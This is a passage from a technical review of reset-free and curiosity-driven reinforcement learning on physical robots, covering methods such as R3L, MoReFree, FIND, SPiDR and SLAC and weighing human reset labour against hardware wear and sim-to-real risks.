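Zhu and colleagues tested R3L on a physical D'Claw, a three-fingered robot hand with nine joints, controlled at ten actions a second and left unattended during training. One task was to turn a valve to within 15° of a target, and the other was to slide beads along a rod to within 2 cm of their targets. The trained policies succeeded from nearly all starting positions, while a version without the perturbation controller failed from most of them. In the bead task, R3L succeeded in more than 80% of tests, compared with 10% for random actions.

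The published training times conflict. One summary gives 17 hours for the valve and 5 for the beads, but the detailed results give 5 hours for the valve and apparently 17 for the beads. The detailed results are more plausible, because the team evaluated the bead policy at around 20 hours.

R3L is important evidence about curiosity on hardware because the perturbation controller selected the robot's actions half the time. In a 17-hour run, it would have selected about 300,000 actions purely for novelty. Zhu and colleagues mention no damage, but they don't report inspecting the joints for wear.

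The set-up also kept the hand from losing the object it was practising with, because the valve turned in place and the beads could not leave the rod. With a loose object, the perturbation controller could have earned a bonus for knocking it off the table, and practice would have stopped until someone picked it up.

### Curiosity that never comes back

A curious robot without resets can also wander too far from its task. In *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2024) studied this in simulation with PEG, an exploration method that seeks states where an ensemble of models disagrees. In one test, a four-legged "ant" had to learn to walk from the middle of a square room to the top right corner. It explored the whole room about evenly, so it spent much of its time in areas that didn't matter for the task. On a physical robot, the extra steps would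 add wear.

Their remedy, MoReFree, sends the agent on a round trip to the task's goal and then back to its starting state with a probability of 0.2, and lets it explore freely after each leg. Otherwise, the agent heads for a goal chosen for its novelty and explores from there. With these settings, the agent spends only about a sixth of its steps heading for the task's goal or the start.

Even this small share improved performance over PEG on the three hardest tasks, by 45% for pushing a block, 13% for picking one up and placing it, and 36% for the ant. Making every trip a round trip worsened the results, which Yang and colleagues attribute to too little exploration.

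The agents and their blocks tended to get stuck in corners and against walls. MoReFree learned to move blocks out of these places, so it could continue without a reset. On a real robot, a gripper reaching into a corner could press hard against the walls, and the simulation did not measure the effects of this contact.

### Tasks that undo each other

A robot may be able to reset one task by practising another. Gupta, Yu and colleagues tested this idea in *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (2021), using a physical four-fingered hand on a Sawyer arm. The hand had to turn an object in its palm, and early in training it often dropped it. A person would normally put the object back, but here the robot moved it to the middle of the table, picked it up, flipped it into its palm and tried again.

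Each of these steps was a task with its own policy and reward. A hand-written "task graph" determined which one the robot practised, depending on where the object was. Whenever the robot dropped the object, it could therefore practise the earlier steps, and as it improved at them, it spent more time on the later ones.

The hand learned all four tasks in about 60 hours and succeeded at the final one about 70% of the time. In a second experiment, it took about 25 hours to learn to insert a pipe into a fitting on the wall and succeeded more than 60% of the time. Gupta and colleagues report no human intervention during either run, but they did a lot of work beforehand. They wrote the rewards and task graphs, set up motion-capture cameras to track the object, and scripted the arm's position for picking it up.

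They also compared their method in simulation with a perturbation controller like R3L's and a reset policy like the one in Leave No Trace. Neither of these baselines mastered inserting a light bulb or dunking a basketball. A robot seeking novelty can move a bead along a rod, but it is much less likely to lift a dropped light bulb back into position, because that takes several precise movements in the right order.

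### Letting an AI model choose what to practise

*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to choose the robot's next task. The system, FIND, ran on a physical Franka arm that already had some ability at eight tasks. These formed four pairs in which each task undoes the other, such as opening and closing a drawer, or hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off.

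Before each attempt, the model looks at the table and works out which of the eight tasks are possible. FIND then favours tasks at which the robot has recently done badly. If $\hat p_i$ is the success rate over the last 20 attempts at task i, the task's weight is

$$w_i = \max(\epsilon,\ 1 - \hat p_i)$$

where ε is a small minimum that keeps every task in use. If one possible task succeeds 90% of the time and another 40%, their weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so the robot chooses the harder one six times out of seven. Afterwards, the vision-language model compares images from before and after the attempt to judge whether it succeeded.

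Although this weighting is not a curiosity bonus, it shares a weakness with prediction error, because a task the robot can never learn keeps the maximum weight. Damage could make this worse. If a worn gripper began to drop mugs, its success rate with mugs would fall and FIND would practise with them more often, unless the model detected that the task was no longer possible. Fang and colleagues report no such case.

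In a typical six-hour run, the arm made 456 attempts and needed a person 30 times:

| Reason for the intervention | Number |
|---|---|
| An object had landed in an awkward position | 21 |
| Objects were too hard to separate | 7 |
| An object was out of reach | 2 |

These interventions would take only 15 minutes in total at 30 seconds each, but a person still had to stay close by because the average gap between them was about 12 minutes and the longest was 48. Over five runs, the average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%.

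Gupta's robot probably managed without help because one of its tasks was to bring a dropped object back to the middle of the table, while FIND had no task for standing a fallen mug upright. Fang and colleagues attribute most of the interventions to positions that were rare in the robot's training data. A vision-language model can recognise such a position, but the arm still needs the skill to get out of it.

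### A robot that catches another robot

Unlike an arm fixed to a table, a humanoid can fall over and may be unable to get up. *Reset-free* methods that rely on moving objects back into place do not solve this problem. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a UR5 arm helps the humanoid, using a compliant controller that lets the arm give way under force. Fang and colleagues describe the arm as a robotic teacher that provides resets, rewards and safety support and sets the training schedule.

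In the earlier example, an arm like this could take over the 300 resets and save the person 2.5 hours of lifting. It could also reduce acute damage by catching the humanoid before it hits the floor. Unlike an external arm, a recovery policy such as the one on the four-legged A1 relies on the robot's own legs to prevent a fall, so it can fail when those legs are too weak or in the wrong place.

A curious robot that relies on a helper arm can explore only within the arm's reach. The arm can also wear out or make mistakes. If it pulled the humanoid upright while one of the humanoid's legs was trapped, for example, it could cause the damage it was meant to prevent.

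### When should the robot ask for help?

A robot that cannot free itself needs to detect this and call someone. In Leave No Trace, the robot requests a manual reset after N failed attempts to return. A larger N means fewer requests but more time stuck. In the simulated puck task, allowing four attempts instead of one cut manual resets by a further factor of 2.5, while the reward fell by less than 25%.

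On a real robot, repeated attempts can also do harm. If a robot has wedged its foot under a cabinet, each attempt to pull it free may strain the same gear. Calling for help after one failure would be better than trying four times, even though it takes more human time. The best N depends on why the robot is stuck, which the rule does not account for.

Other systems ask for help before the robot acts. According to Fang and colleagues, KnowNo (2023) estimates how uncertain a language model is about its plan and uses this to determine when the robot needs a person. That could help when an instruction is ambiguous, but the robot may still trip over a cable when the estimated uncertainty is low.

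People can also advise a robot remotely. In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023), people on the internet compared pairs of states and picked the one closer to the goal. The robot used their answers to choose where to explore next, considering only places that its past experience suggested it could reach. In simulation, an earlier method without this reachability check often chose impossible goals and got trapped.

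Balsells and colleagues tested the system on two physical robots. A wheeled TurtleBot learned to cross a living room in eight hours with 453 answers from 40 people, and a Franka arm learned to push a bowl in one hour with 200 answers from 22 people. Both robots started with about ten human-guided demonstrations. People answering over the internet can steer a robot away from a dead end, but they can't physically free it if it gets stuck. The team lists unsafe exploration among the system's limitations.

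Some requests for help are unavoidable. Nguyen and Cheng (2023), in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, note that a robot without prior knowledge cannot avoid all resets in most settings, since it has to learn which states to avoid. They prove that the number of resets can still grow much more slowly than the number of attempts K. For a simplified class of environments, their bound grows roughly as

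$$\text{resets} \propto \sqrt{K}$$

so 100 times as many attempts would raise the bound only tenfold.

The proof assumes that some policy could avoid a reset from every state in which an attempt begins. A robot with a broken leg may have no such policy, so a person would have to repair it before the next attempt. That repair counts as one reset in the bound, the same as picking up a fallen block.

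### Less labour, more wear

A robot that doesn't need a person to reset it can run for longer, and every extra hour adds wear. Gupta and colleagues built their robot hand to cope with this. They say it can do more than 100 hours of contact-rich work without breaking, and that a faulty joint is quick to repair. Leo averaged five minutes between failures when learning from scratch. At that rate, it would have broken down about 720 times in a 60-hour run.

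A robot that resets itself has to move during the reset. In R3L, for example, the perturbation controller accounts for half of all motion. This motion creates useful starting points, but it loads the same joints as the task.

An invented comparison shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Suppose the legged robot from the first example could learn the same behaviour without regular resets, but needed 20 hours of motion in place of 10 because it spent half its time recovering. It still needs a person 15 times, for a total of 7.5 minutes, or 0.125 hours. If a repair takes three hours of work and the MTBF is m hours, the expected labour is

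$$\text{with resets: } 2.5 + \frac{10 \times 3}{m}, \qquad \text{reset-free: } 0.125 + \frac{20 \times 3}{m}$$

| MTBF | Labour with a person resetting | Labour without regular resets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 2.8 hours | 0.7 hours |
| 10 hours | 5.5 hours | 6.1 hours |
| 0.5 hours | 62.5 hours | 120.1 hours |

Reset-free learning saves labour here only if the robot runs for more than about 12.6 hours between failures. This threshold assumes that every hour of motion is equally hard on the robot. It is lower if the recovery movements are gentler than the falls they replace, and higher if standing up strains the robot more than anything else it does.

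The comparison also leaves out the value of having someone there. A person who picks up a robot every two minutes may hear a grinding gear or notice a loose screw. An unattended robot may keep going until the part fails, which may damage other parts.

A reset policy that checks only joint angles or camera images would count a return to the starting pose as a success, even if a gear tooth had cracked. The robot could make a standard test movement after each return and compare the motor current, temperature and backlash with earlier measurements. If they had changed too much, it could stop and call for a repair before exploring further.

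## How much of the exploration can be done in simulation first?

For some tasks, a robot can do all its curious exploration in simulation. Physical robots have opened doors, moved packages and jumped over gaps using policies learned this way. But simulators leave out most of the ways a robot wears out and reproduce some kinds of contact badly, so other tasks still require learning on hardware.

### From thousands of simulated robots to one real one

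The procedure starts with many simulated copies of the robot exploring at the same time. In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran 4,096 copies of a Unitree A1. If each copy moved for one hour, they would gather 4,096 hours of experience. A physical robot that broke down every five minutes, as Leo did when learning from scratch, would need about 49,000 repairs to gather as much.

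Each copy learns from a reward of the form

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \eta\, r_{\text{curiosity}} - \sum_i w_i c_i$$

The terms $c_i$ penalise jerky or forceful motion, such as high torque or a sudden change of command, and the weights $w_i$ set the strength of each penalty. Some methods leave out the task reward.

Designers also give each copy slightly different physics, such as more friction, a heavier body or weaker motors. This method, called domain randomisation, trains the policy to work across a range of conditions that should include the real ones.

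Finally, the designers copy the finished policy to the robot. The policy turns sensor readings into motor commands without using the networks that calculated the novelty bonus, so those networks stay in the simulator and the real robot receives no bonus.

### Curiosity about doors and packages

In *Curiosity-Driven Learning of Joint Locomotion and Manipulation Tasks*, Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2023) used this procedure on a four-legged robot with a wheel at the end of each leg, which can balance on its back wheels and use its front legs as arms. They describe their work as the first successful use of RND on a real-world robotic task, although R3L had already used an RND bonus in training a real robot hand in 2020.

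The task reward for opening a door was 1 point per step, given only while the door stood between about 86° and 120° open. To help the robot find this reward, the team added an RND bonus based on a short list of measurements, which they call the "curiosity state": the angles and speeds of the hinge and handle, and the robot's distance from the handle, capped at 2 metres.

The list leaves out the robot's joint angles, so a strange pose earns no bonus unless it changes something about the door. This should make the robot less likely to move to its joint limits. The bonus could still reward slamming the door, because an unusual hinge speed counts as new.

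Schwarke and colleagues trained each version ten times in simulation. They counted a run as successful if the finished policy completed the task in more than a quarter of its attempts.

| Added to the task reward | Push door | Pull door | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RND on all the robot's observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand-designed rewards for getting closer to the goal | 10 | 0 | 0 |
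| RND on the curiosity state, weight 100 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| RND on the curiosity state, weight 200 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| RND on the curiosity state, weight 300 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The robot learned to stand still when it had no curiosity bonus. With the bonus, it first learned to stand, then began playing with the door handle, then opened the door slightly while still working the handle, and finally discovered the task reward. In the package task, it pushed the package around a table, learned to grip it between its front wheels, wiggled it and moved it closer to the bin. Different random starts led to different behaviour, including several poses for holding the door open.

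To stop the robot from throwing the package, the team ended an attempt if the robot let go too far from the bin. When they also simulated the camera's limited field of view, the robot leaned over the bin to keep the package in sight, and fell.

Simulation also let the team tolerate rough behaviour early in training that could cause damage on hardware. For the package task, they kept the penalties for forceful motion at a tenth of their final strength during the first 1,000 of 2,000 training updates, then raised them gradually. This let the robot learn to move the package before it had to be gentle. Huang's simulated hand, which faced the full impact penalty from the start, learned to avoid contact altogether.

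The physical robot opened a push door more than 15 times in a row and delivered a package more than five times in a row. It once lost its grip on the package but quickly picked it up again. These are good results for a robot balancing on two wheels, but the samples are small. A policy that failed one attempt in ten would still have a 21% chance of opening the door 15 times in a row and a 59% chance of making five deliveries in a row. The team did not test pull doors on hardware because the real robot lacked the hooks that the simulated one used.

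The motions were fast, at about 2.5 seconds for a door and 1.5 seconds for a package. To make the robot gentler, Schwarke and colleagues suggest a task reward that does not favour speed, or Huang's bonus for surprise about impact penalties. They report no measurements of force or wear on the hardware.

### Skill discovery on four-legged robots

Later projects used skill discovery in simulation and ran the results on four-legged robots. In *Constrained Skill Discovery*, Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024) wanted skills that an ANYmal robot could perform safely at different speeds. A network φ reduces the robot's state to a point on a two-dimensional map, and each skill z is an arrow on that map. For an attempt of N steps, the reward at each step is

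$$r_{\text{curiosity}} = \frac{1}{1+\sigma \lVert N(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)) - z \rVert^2}$$

where σ is a scaling factor. The robot earns the most when its movement on the map matches both the direction and the length of the arrow. With 300 steps, an arrow of length 50 calls for a movement of 0.17 per step, and an arrow of length 10 for only 0.03. Earlier methods such as METRA rewarded the robot for going as far as possible in the arrow's direction, so almost every skill was a fast one. In simulation, a robot trained with METRA overshot its target several times and eventually fell.

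The simulated ANYmal also needed help to stay upright. With the skill-discovery reward alone, it fell down and rolled around. Ending an attempt when its body touched the ground was enough for it to learn to walk, much as the tilt limit helped SelMo's humanoid learn to balance. Atanassov and colleagues say in the main text that the extra penalties only make the motion smoother and better-looking, but in the appendix they describe them as necessary for hardware. Both statements can be true if the robot can learn to walk without the penalties but the resulting gait is unsafe on hardware.

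*Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (Rho, Garg and colleagues, 2025) combined METRA with a simple reward for moving forwards. Its method, SDAX, adjusts the weight of the METRA bonus during training, raising it when changes that make the skills more varied also improve the task reward and lowering it when they do not. In the leaping task, the weight started at 10 and gradually fell.

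Rho and colleagues added most of the sensor noise and variation in physics only after the robot had learned to clear the obstacles. Too much noise during skill discovery made training unstable because it hid the differences between states that the bonus was meant to reward. The robot therefore explored mostly in a simulation with less noise and variation than the real world, and needed a short second phase of training to make the results robust.

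The most dangerous behaviour, a "wall-jump", was tested in simulation but not on hardware. The robot had to run at a wall, kick off it, flip and land. When rewarded only for following the planned path, it crashed its back into the wall. With the skill-discovery bonus added, it learned the whole manoeuvre.

Cui and colleagues trained 100 skills with MOD-Skill, a method that uses three separate networks to check whether the skills differ in speed, tilt and joint movements. In a version where a single network checked all three together, the reward rose quickly, but most of the skills were different ways of standing still. The three-network version covered 58.7% of the measured range of motion in simulation, compared with 49.6% for the best single-network version.

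| Project | Penalties during training | Hardware test |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarke and colleagues | Torque, joint speed and acceleration, sudden changes of command; for packages, also force on the table and package speed | Wheeled-legged robot: over 15 doors and over five packages, no failures |
| Atanassov and colleagues | Excessive joint speed, acceleration, sudden changes of command, energy use, collisions, tilt | ANYmal: reached two targets in succession |
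| Rho and colleagues | Motor effort, exceeding joint or torque limits | Unitree A1: leapt a 46 cm gap, climbed a 25 cm platform, crawled under a 27 cm obstacle; no success rate |
| Cui and colleagues | Torque, acceleration, sudden changes of command, collisions, bouncing and rocking | Unitree A1: several kinds of movement; no success rate |

### What the simulators leave out

These penalties probably reduce wear, but none measures it. Like PADA, a penalty for sudden changes of command discourages some torque reversals, but it doesn't count how often gear teeth strike each other. Schwarke's, Rho's and Cui's teams varied friction and mass, and some also varied motor strength, delays or the door's resistance. None of their published lists of what they varied includes backlash, motor temperature, cable strain or breakage.

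In a simulator that doesn't model backlash, a rapid reversal uses some energy but never chips a gear tooth. In one that doesn't model heat, the robot can hold a strenuous pose indefinitely. Rho and colleagues varied motor strength by 10% in either direction, which may help a policy cope with a hot, weakened motor but does not train it to keep the motor cool. A simulator that leaves out cables would let a robot like the iCub reach shoulder poses that strain the cables on the real machine.

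Programmers can add a measure such as Leo's fatigue count only for problems they already know about, and a curious robot may find a harmful movement that nobody thought to model.

### Why a curious agent may seek out the simulator's errors

Even without a curiosity reward, training can exploit errors in a simulator. Suppose a gentle gait scores 10 points both in simulation and on the real robot, while a violent one scores 6 on the robot but 12 in simulation because of a physics error. A learner trained in simulation will choose the violent gait. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) calls this "Simulation Optimization Bias" and warns that the resulting behaviour can damage the robot. The paper's method varies the simulated physics and estimates the bias to decide when training can stop.

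Curiosity could make the problem worse, because a simulator's errors tend to produce strange results. Imagine a crude simulator that checks for contact every 5 milliseconds and treats the floor as a spring with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m. A 0.5 kg foot moving down at 2 m/s can sink up to 1 cm into the floor before the simulator reacts. It arrives with 1 joule of kinetic energy, but the compressed spring suddenly holds

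$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100{,}000 \times 0.01^2 = 5 \text{ joules}$$

Even if the simulator calculates the rest of the bounce exactly, the foot leaves the simulated floor with 6 joules of kinetic energy, at almost 5 m/s. How far the foot sinks into the floor depends on the exact moment of contact, so the bounce is also hard to predict. A prediction-error bonus would keep rewarding the robot for stamping, and a novelty bonus would reward the unusual poses that follow. On a real floor, the same stamping would send the impact through the robot's legs and gears.

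This example is invented, and modern simulators handle contact better. None of the four hardware projects above reported a curious agent exploiting this kind of error. The motionless skills in Cui's single-network comparison came from a weakness in the reward, not in the physics.

In the simulated door task, pressing the handle once unlocked the door for the rest of the attempt. An agent could have exploited this simplification by letting go of the handle before pushing, which on a real door might mean pushing against a closed latch. The physical robot avoided this by pressing the handle and pushing at the same time.

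### Penalising movements that depend on the simulator

Varying the simulator's physics does not guarantee safety, because training usually averages over the variations. Suppose a robot falls on every attempt in one of ten simulated worlds and never falls in the other nine. Its average is 0.1 falls per attempt, which satisfies a limit of 0.2. But if the real world resembles the simulation where it falls, the robot will fall every time.

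As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, make the robot avoid movements whose outcome depends strongly on the details of the simulation. At each step, they simulate the same action in n versions of the world and add the variance of the results to the safety cost:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(s'_{1,j}, \dots, s'_{n,j})$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is measurement j of the next state in version i, and λ sets the degree of caution. If the predicted body height varies by 1 cm after a slow step and 10 cm after a fast turn, the penalty for body height is 100 times as large for the turn. In their simulated tests, eight versions were enough to stay within the safety limits.

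The tests used a physical race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1, with no curiosity bonus. Ordinary domain randomisation met the safety limits in simulation but broke them by a wide margin on both robots, while SPiDR stayed within them. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without a fall, while another method designed for safe transfer succeeded in 12% of trials and fell in the rest. Each policy had five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. The results are good evidence that training with varied physics alone can produce unsafe policies, but there were too few trials to rule out rare failures.

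SPiDR penalises variation between simulators, which is very close to the disagreement between learned models that ensemble methods reward. Learned models' predictions converge with more data, while predictions from simulators with different friction continue to differ. A robot could therefore receive a bonus where its learned models still disagree and a penalty where the simulators differ. This combination is an inference from the two methods and still needs testing.

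As and colleagues prove that a policy meets the real safety limit on average if the penalty is large enough to cover the difference between simulation and reality. In practice, they estimate that difference from how much the simulators' predictions vary. If every simulator leaves out backlash, their predictions will match even for a movement that breaks gear teeth, and the penalty will not account for the damage.

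### Should robots explore on hardware at all?

The main reasons to keep exploration in simulation are safety and speed. A simulated robot can learn from accidents that would destroy a real one. *A Survey of Robot Manipulation in Contact* (2021) notes that exploration on physical robots is often hazardous because touching stiff objects can produce high forces.

*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a realistic simulator can hinder exploration, though its argument concerns robots that explore with random noise, not curiosity. If a humanoid doubles in size, the joint stiffness it needs to hold itself up grows about 16-fold, but its motors' maximum torque grows only eightfold. The same random change in a joint's target angle then takes twice the share of the available torque, so the robot keeps hitting its torque limits and learns slowly.

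Morgenstein and colleagues let a simulated Apollo humanoid learn to walk without torque limits, speed limits, joint friction or delays. A second network learned to predict the resulting movements, and a new policy imitated them in a realistic simulator before running on the physical robot. This approach would give a curious agent more freedom, but also more chances to discover movements that no real motor could produce, which the second simulator would have to remove. The researchers showed that the process can work on one robot, but did not report success rates or wear.

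The opposing argument is that simulators leave out some of what a robot needs to learn. Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025), in *SLAC*, point out that an accurate simulation can take months to tune, and that sponges, marker traces and poured liquids remain very hard to simulate. A robot's body also changes as its parts wear, and a simulator built from measurements of the new robot will not include these changes. URSA, which learned its gaits on a physical robot dog, shows that exploration on hardware is possible under a safety constraint.

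Early learning is better done in simulation, because a legged robot may do little more than fall and roll at that stage. Exploring on hardware is most justified when the task depends on materials or contacts that the simulator models inaccurately.

### Exploring with movements learned in simulation

In SLAC, a simulated robot first uses skill discovery to learn a set of short movements in a rough simulator that takes less than 20 minutes to build for each scene. Penalties discourage large or sudden actions, collisions and excessive force. The physical robot then learns its task by choosing only from the learned movements.

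A skill in SLAC has several separate settings, each meant to control one thing, such as the position of the base, the direction of the camera or contact with a table. If $z^i$ is one setting, $s^i$ the part of the state it should control and $s^{\neg i}$ everything else, the bonus is

$$r_{\text{curiosity}} = \sum_i \big[\log q_i(z^i \mid s^i) - \lambda \log q'_i(z^i \mid s^{\neg i})\big]$$

where $q_i$ and $q'_i$ are networks that try to guess the setting. The robot earns more when $s^i$ reveals the setting, and less when the rest of the state reveals it too. This makes it easier to change one part of a movement without disturbing the others.

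Hu and colleagues tested SLAC on a two-armed Tiago robot, which had to wipe a whiteboard, wipe it while avoiding an obstacle, and sweep rubbish into a tray or a bag. The robot trained for ten million steps in simulation, equivalent to about 278 hours at ten steps a second, and then for 50 minutes per task on hardware. Adding up the four tasks gives these totals:

| Method | Successes in 40 tests | Safety violations while learning on hardware |
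|---|---|---|
| SLAC | 33 | 5 |
| Learning from scratch on hardware | 0 | 45 |
| Policy from simulation, no further learning | 8 | Not applicable |
| Simulation data, then learning on hardware | 9 | 130 |

SLAC averaged one violation every 40 minutes of learning on hardware. The robot that started with data from simulation averaged one every minute and a half, almost three times as often as the robot that started from scratch. So experience in simulation does not by itself make later exploration safer. One possible reason is that the robot with simulated experience reached the objects sooner and had more chances to make bad contact.

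The main experiments do not include a version of SLAC without the safety penalties, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the penalties and how much from restricting the robot's movements. The set of movements also stays fixed on hardware, so if a task needs a motion that the robot never learned in simulation, more practice will not produce it.

SLAC's robot pursued a task reward on hardware. Adding a curiosity bonus at that stage could lead the robot to repeat whichever permitted movement had the least predictable result, such as pressing a sponge against the whiteboard. The force penalties would offer limited protection against this, because the robot learned to avoid them in a simulator that does not reproduce such contact accurately.
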